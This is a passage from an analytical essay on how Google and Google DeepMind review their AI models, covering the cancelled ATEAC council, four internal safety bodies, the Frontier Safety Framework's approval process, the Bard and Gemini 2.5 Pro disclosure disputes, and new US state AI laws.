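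James (2019) blamed the protesters in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*. She wrote that Google had given in to "a rage mob" and that the other members had lost the chance to question her about her views. She compared the hostility to what she had faced at 12 as one of the first black children at a white school in Richmond, Virginia.

Bryson, who did not share James's politics, made a more specific case that something useful had been lost. She wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was going to spend an entire day of its first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition. People at Google told her that they had picked members who knew things Google didn't, and who would be blunt but also listen and change their minds. She thought the group would have tested the policy well and that everyone would be less safe without it, including the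 disadvantaged people whom the protesters wanted to protect. Her claim is plausible, since advice is easiest to use while a policy is still in draft, but nobody can check it because the council never met.

Others blamed Google's choices and the way it made them. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out in MIT Technology Review that Google had announced the council without explaining how it chose the members. Patrick Lin, who had written about DeepMind's secret ethics board in 2014, complained that only one of the eight was a philosopher. Bryson answers that ATEAC was an advisory council on technology, not an ethics board, but she confirms that Google told members late who their colleagues were. It should have been easy for Google to ask the members, or some of its staff, about the list before publishing it, and Floridi's objection would probably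 have come up.

MIT Technology Review suggested that Google also had a political motive and had included James and Gibbens to appease right-wing critics. It noted that Sundar Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the launch. James wrote that Heritage relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and that she found the invitation reassuring, given reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. If the magazine is right, Brin's complaint applies to Google as well, since it was using the outsiders for its own ends.

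Other critics thought even a well-chosen council would have changed little. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a body needs the authority to say no to projects. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could alter products that engineers revise constantly. Vox's Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, argued that company ethics boards are mostly not equipped to make progress on hard questions. Bryson agreed that the council lacked control over Google but disagreed about how much this mattered, saying there was "never meant to be executive control of Google by the council".

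These critics are right about binding power, and the health panel's history supports them. ATEAC would have had less information and less freedom to publish, while advising on decisions that mattered far more to Google. It might still have improved the face recognition policy, as the health reviewers improved Streams. But if Google had wanted to sell face recognition to a customer the council distrusted, the members could only have objected or resigned. Boing Boing carried a suggestion for a stronger council, which would publish specific recommendations and require Google to say whether it had followed them and why. Google could still reject the advice, but it would be harder to ignore.

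Employees, who had no formal role, got Google to drop ATEAC. Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review found this encouraging, and it is an argument for relying on staff instead of outside members, since staff know the products and the company needs them. But Google lost little by giving up an advisory council, and it would lose more by refusing the classified military work that employees asked Pichai to turn down in 2026.

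Outside members still have advantages over staff, because they can know things that nobody in the company knows and their careers don't depend on its managers. But they may have rival interests, they have little time, and they can misunderstand what they see, as Burbidge apparently did. A company can also use their reputations while ignoring their advice. Most of these problems have partial remedies, such as setting rules on conflicts of interest, paying members for their time, and requiring the company to respond publicly. DeepMind tried some of these with the health panel, but neither DeepMind nor Google gave its panel any power that the company could not take back.

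Google promised in 2019 to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". It appears not to have announced another standing council of outsiders since, and its employees were still asking for a permanent ethics board in 2026.

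## The internal councils and whether they can overrule Alphabet

Since cancelling ATEAC, Google has left most reviews of its AI to its own staff, managers and directors. It has described four internal bodies that help review Google DeepMind's work. The descriptions are short, so most of the public evidence about each body's powers comes from the verbs Google used to describe it.

### The four bodies

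The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. In April 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, according to the post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The AGI Safety Council (ASC) studies the risks of AGI. Shane Legg, who led the council and co-wrote the post, described its job as "making recommendations on safety measures". The two councils worked closely together, "advising and partnering with" research and product teams.

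Neither description includes a right to refuse anything. Teams usually listen to a chief operating officer, so the RSC's advice probably has some influence. But Ibrahim also has to keep the company running, and both she and King work for the organisation whose projects they review.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described two more bodies in February. One is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases". "Approves" is the only verb in any of these descriptions that implies a decision, and the forum can presumably refuse releases too. However, Google's description does not specify a chair, members or voting rule, or whether anyone can reverse the forum's decisions.

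The AGI Futures Council sits much higher in the company, with members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and the management team on technical safety, international standards, scientific moonshots, and how to spread AGI's benefits. Some of its members could help stop a model, but they would have to do it as directors or executives, because the council only makes recommendations. The directors on the council also depend on Larry Page's and Sergey Brin's votes for their board seats.

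Google did not mention the RSC or the ASC in its account of these forums, so it is unclear how their advice reaches Launch Review. Google also did not mention the Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of executives that Hassabis presented to DeepMind's staff in 2021 as their new ethics board.

### How a dangerous model would reach a decision

Google DeepMind sets out its rules for severe risks in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The newest version on its website is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

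The rules depend on critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has set CCLs for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, helping with cyberattacks, manipulating people, and speeding up or automating AI research. Version 3.1 also has lower "tracked" levels for some risks, which trigger a lighter process when the possible harm is significant but not severe.

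Suppose a new Gemini model could give a group with modest resources real help with a biological attack. Before the model's first release outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" on it. They give it extra tools and computing time, since outsiders may later find ways to get more out of it than a simple test would. They also set an alert threshold, which should trip before a model reaches the CCL. When a model trips it, staff work out how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If they decide the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the plan can include changing the threshold.

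This model has reached the CCL, so its developers need safeguards. They might train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, verify users' identities and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get around its refusals). They then test whether attackers can defeat these measures. They also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. For this CCL, Google DeepMind recommends a security standard that includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

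The developers next assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a checkable argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function" reviews the assessment and the safety case. Google DeepMind may release the model externally only after this function finds the remaining risk acceptable. If staff later make a material change to the safety case, for example after an incident, it goes back for another review.

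This procedure has a point at which somebody can refuse, which DeepMind's health panel and ATEAC never had. It also gives reviewers a document with a claim they can test, instead of a general question about whether a product seems responsible.

### What the reviewers may decide

The governance function has a lot of discretion over what counts as acceptable. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model, and what other companies have released. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a competitor already sells a similar model with few safeguards. This is sound for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for the rest.

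The security rules allow similar discretion. Google DeepMind can use less protection than recommended if it judges that level adequate, for instance because others protect similar models to the same degree. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

The review also covers release better than development. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires an acceptable finding on the safeguards before external release, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could automate AI research, because such models could do harm without being released. Even for these models, further development doesn't require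 an acceptable finding on the safeguards, although the security rules still apply.

The current framework is much weaker than the 2014 ethics board, which by Hodson's account was to control AGI technology itself. Under the framework, Google could build AGI, train it further and fully own it before the question of a release came up.

The framework also relies on Google's own judgement about how fast its research is moving. Google DeepMind argues that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that parts of the work are becoming automated while humans stay involved. Google's researchers are in the best position to know this, but they work for the company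 that would face stricter rules if they concluded otherwise.

### Who approves, and who can overturn a refusal

Google DeepMind has become a little vaguer about who makes the decision. On 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its ban on weapons work, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced that an "appropriate corporate governance body" would review safety cases. In the 2026 version, a "governance function" makes the decision, which could be a committee, a department or one executive. The Launch Review forum fits the description, since it approves model releases, but the framework's three-sentence section on governance doesn't name it. In that section, Google DeepMind says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures".

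A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer considered it an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but called the governance section thin because it does not explain who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted firmer commitments on outside experts, whom Google DeepMind promises to involve only "as needed". Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

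Escalation is the most important of these omissions. In most companies, escalating a dispute means taking it to a more senior manager, and at Google that path leads to Sundar Pichai and then to Alphabet's board. If Launch Review refused a model that Pichai wanted to release, nothing in the published procedure would stop him from reversing the refusal, replacing the reviewers or changing the framework. Reviewers could resign or talk to the press, and a public framework makes a broken promise easier to spot, but Google's leaders faced the same constraints when they signed the Pentagon deal.

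### The change of leadership in August 2026

Until August 2026, a dispute over a release would normally have gone through Demis Hassabis before it reached Pichai. On 5 August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over Google DeepMind as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and remains Google's chief AI architect.

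Neither man's message mentions the safety councils, and the formal chain of command is much the same, because Hassabis also reported to Pichai. The change is mostly in personnel. Hassabis had come to rely on influence from inside Google, and he now plans to "advise" Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, the same verb Google uses for its councils. He will still work with Pichai on AGI strategy and may have more time for it than before, but he no longer runs the organisation that decides whether a model is ready.

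*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers said power was slowly moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. They worried that without Hassabis the old "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The reply leaves open who controls the results of the research, as did DeepMind's statement after the independence talks failed in 2021.

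A small piece of evidence supports the engineers. The GovAI reviewer noticed that the April framework refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This may be only a lawyer's edit, but it is consistent with Google treating DeepMind's safety rules as its own.

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that nobody had pushed him out and that he had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. They said he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive, so he does not appear to have lost a fight over safety. One Google executive said people inside the company felt the change would speed up AI development. Albergotti wrote that Google's models were about six months behind the best on coding, and Pichai told staff to "move fast". Reviewers are most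 likely to face pressure in these conditions, and Google made no public change to their powers to help them resist it.

### Bard and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google faced similar pressure in early 2023, when it was rushing to answer OpenAI's ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard. The New York Times reported in April that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had recommended blocking the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, who directed the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google launched Bard in March.

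Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers had no role in deciding whether to go ahead. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

The reviewers worked for Google, and the launch came a month before the merger that created Google DeepMind, so the case does not directly test the present councils. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the recommendation disappeared before anyone senior had to reject it, and a formal veto would not prevent that. Reviewers need a right to present their objections to decision-makers in their own words, and Google has not published any such rule for the RSC or Launch Review.

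Google DeepMind's framework was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. Google called the model its most capable yet but did not publish a model card, which describes a model's safety tests and known risks. Critics said the omission broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

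Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. It later published a six-page model card and promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was fully available to the public. Kevin Bankston, an AI policy adviser, called the card's information on safety testing "meager".

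That August, British lawmakers complained in a letter quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. Google DeepMind replied that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, and that the company was keeping its public commitments.

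If that reply is accurate, Google had done at least some of the safety work but failed to disclose it, which is less serious than releasing an untested model. But for weeks nobody outside Google could tell which had happened, and the British lawmakers were still asking about the tests five months after the release. A council with binding power could have required the card before release, so either no council had that power or none chose to use it.

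In both cases Google's defence depended partly on what it called the product. Bard was an "experiment", and the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a "preview". The 2025 framework had the same loophole, because it required approval of a safety case only before "general availability", and a company can let many people use a model before calling it generally available. Version 3.1 mostly closes this gap by requiring approval for all external deployments except low-risk ones, such as a release to a few trusted testers, and even those need the governance function's agreement.

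Google's descriptions of its councils give no example of a release that any of them refused. The closest case is the drone contract that Google stopped bidding for, which was not a model release. This doesn't prove that the councils are powerless, because developers who expect a refusal may fix the problem first, and a company has little reason to announce that it almost released something dangerous. A refusal might also look like any other delay. For example, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August 2026, which Nolan reported as a sign that Google was struggling to keep up. But without a known refusal, the public has to take the forum's independence on trust.

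Outside graders have the same problem, since they can score only what a company discloses. In its *Google Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave Google a zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data, after Google answered that it used "most of these industry methods". The score doesn't cover governance, but Google's three sentences on who approves a model are hardly more specific.

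### What internal reviewers do better

There is still a good case for reviewing models internally, partly because it is faster. Between 26 August and 5 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page recorded new or updated cards for seven models or groups of models. Most of these would have come out between meetings of a council like ATEAC. Staff can also test a model repeatedly while its developers are still changing it, when safety problems are easiest to fix.

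Insiders can see unreleased models, training data and security arrangements that Google would never show to a panel free to talk to the press. Some are also among the best-qualified people in the field. Legg, for example, has worked on AGI for longer than most of its critics, but he has a conflict of interest because he works for the company that wants to release the model.

Google has tried to get some of the benefits of outside oversight by letting outsiders test its models. For Gemini 3, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent firms, including Apollo Research. The Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent testing for biological and similar threats, cyberattacks and manipulation. If an outside tester finds something alarming, it is harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know. But Google chooses most of the testers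 and alone decides what to do about their findings.

### What state law adds

Three American states have begun to write some of this into law, which Alphabet's leaders cannot repeal the way they can close a panel. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 report in The Paypers, a trade publication, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The publicity would probably hurt Google more than the fine, which is trivial for a company that took in $120 billion in a single quarter.

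Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and auditors could answer questions that Google has left open, such as whether reviewers saw the full safety case before a launch and whether a manager overruled them.

These are mainly duties to publish, report and submit to inspection, and they do not give an outsider a vote on whether Google releases a particular model. Their value will also depend on what Google writes in its framework, because checking whether a named committee approved a model is much easier for an auditor than checking whether an unnamed "function" was the appropriate one.
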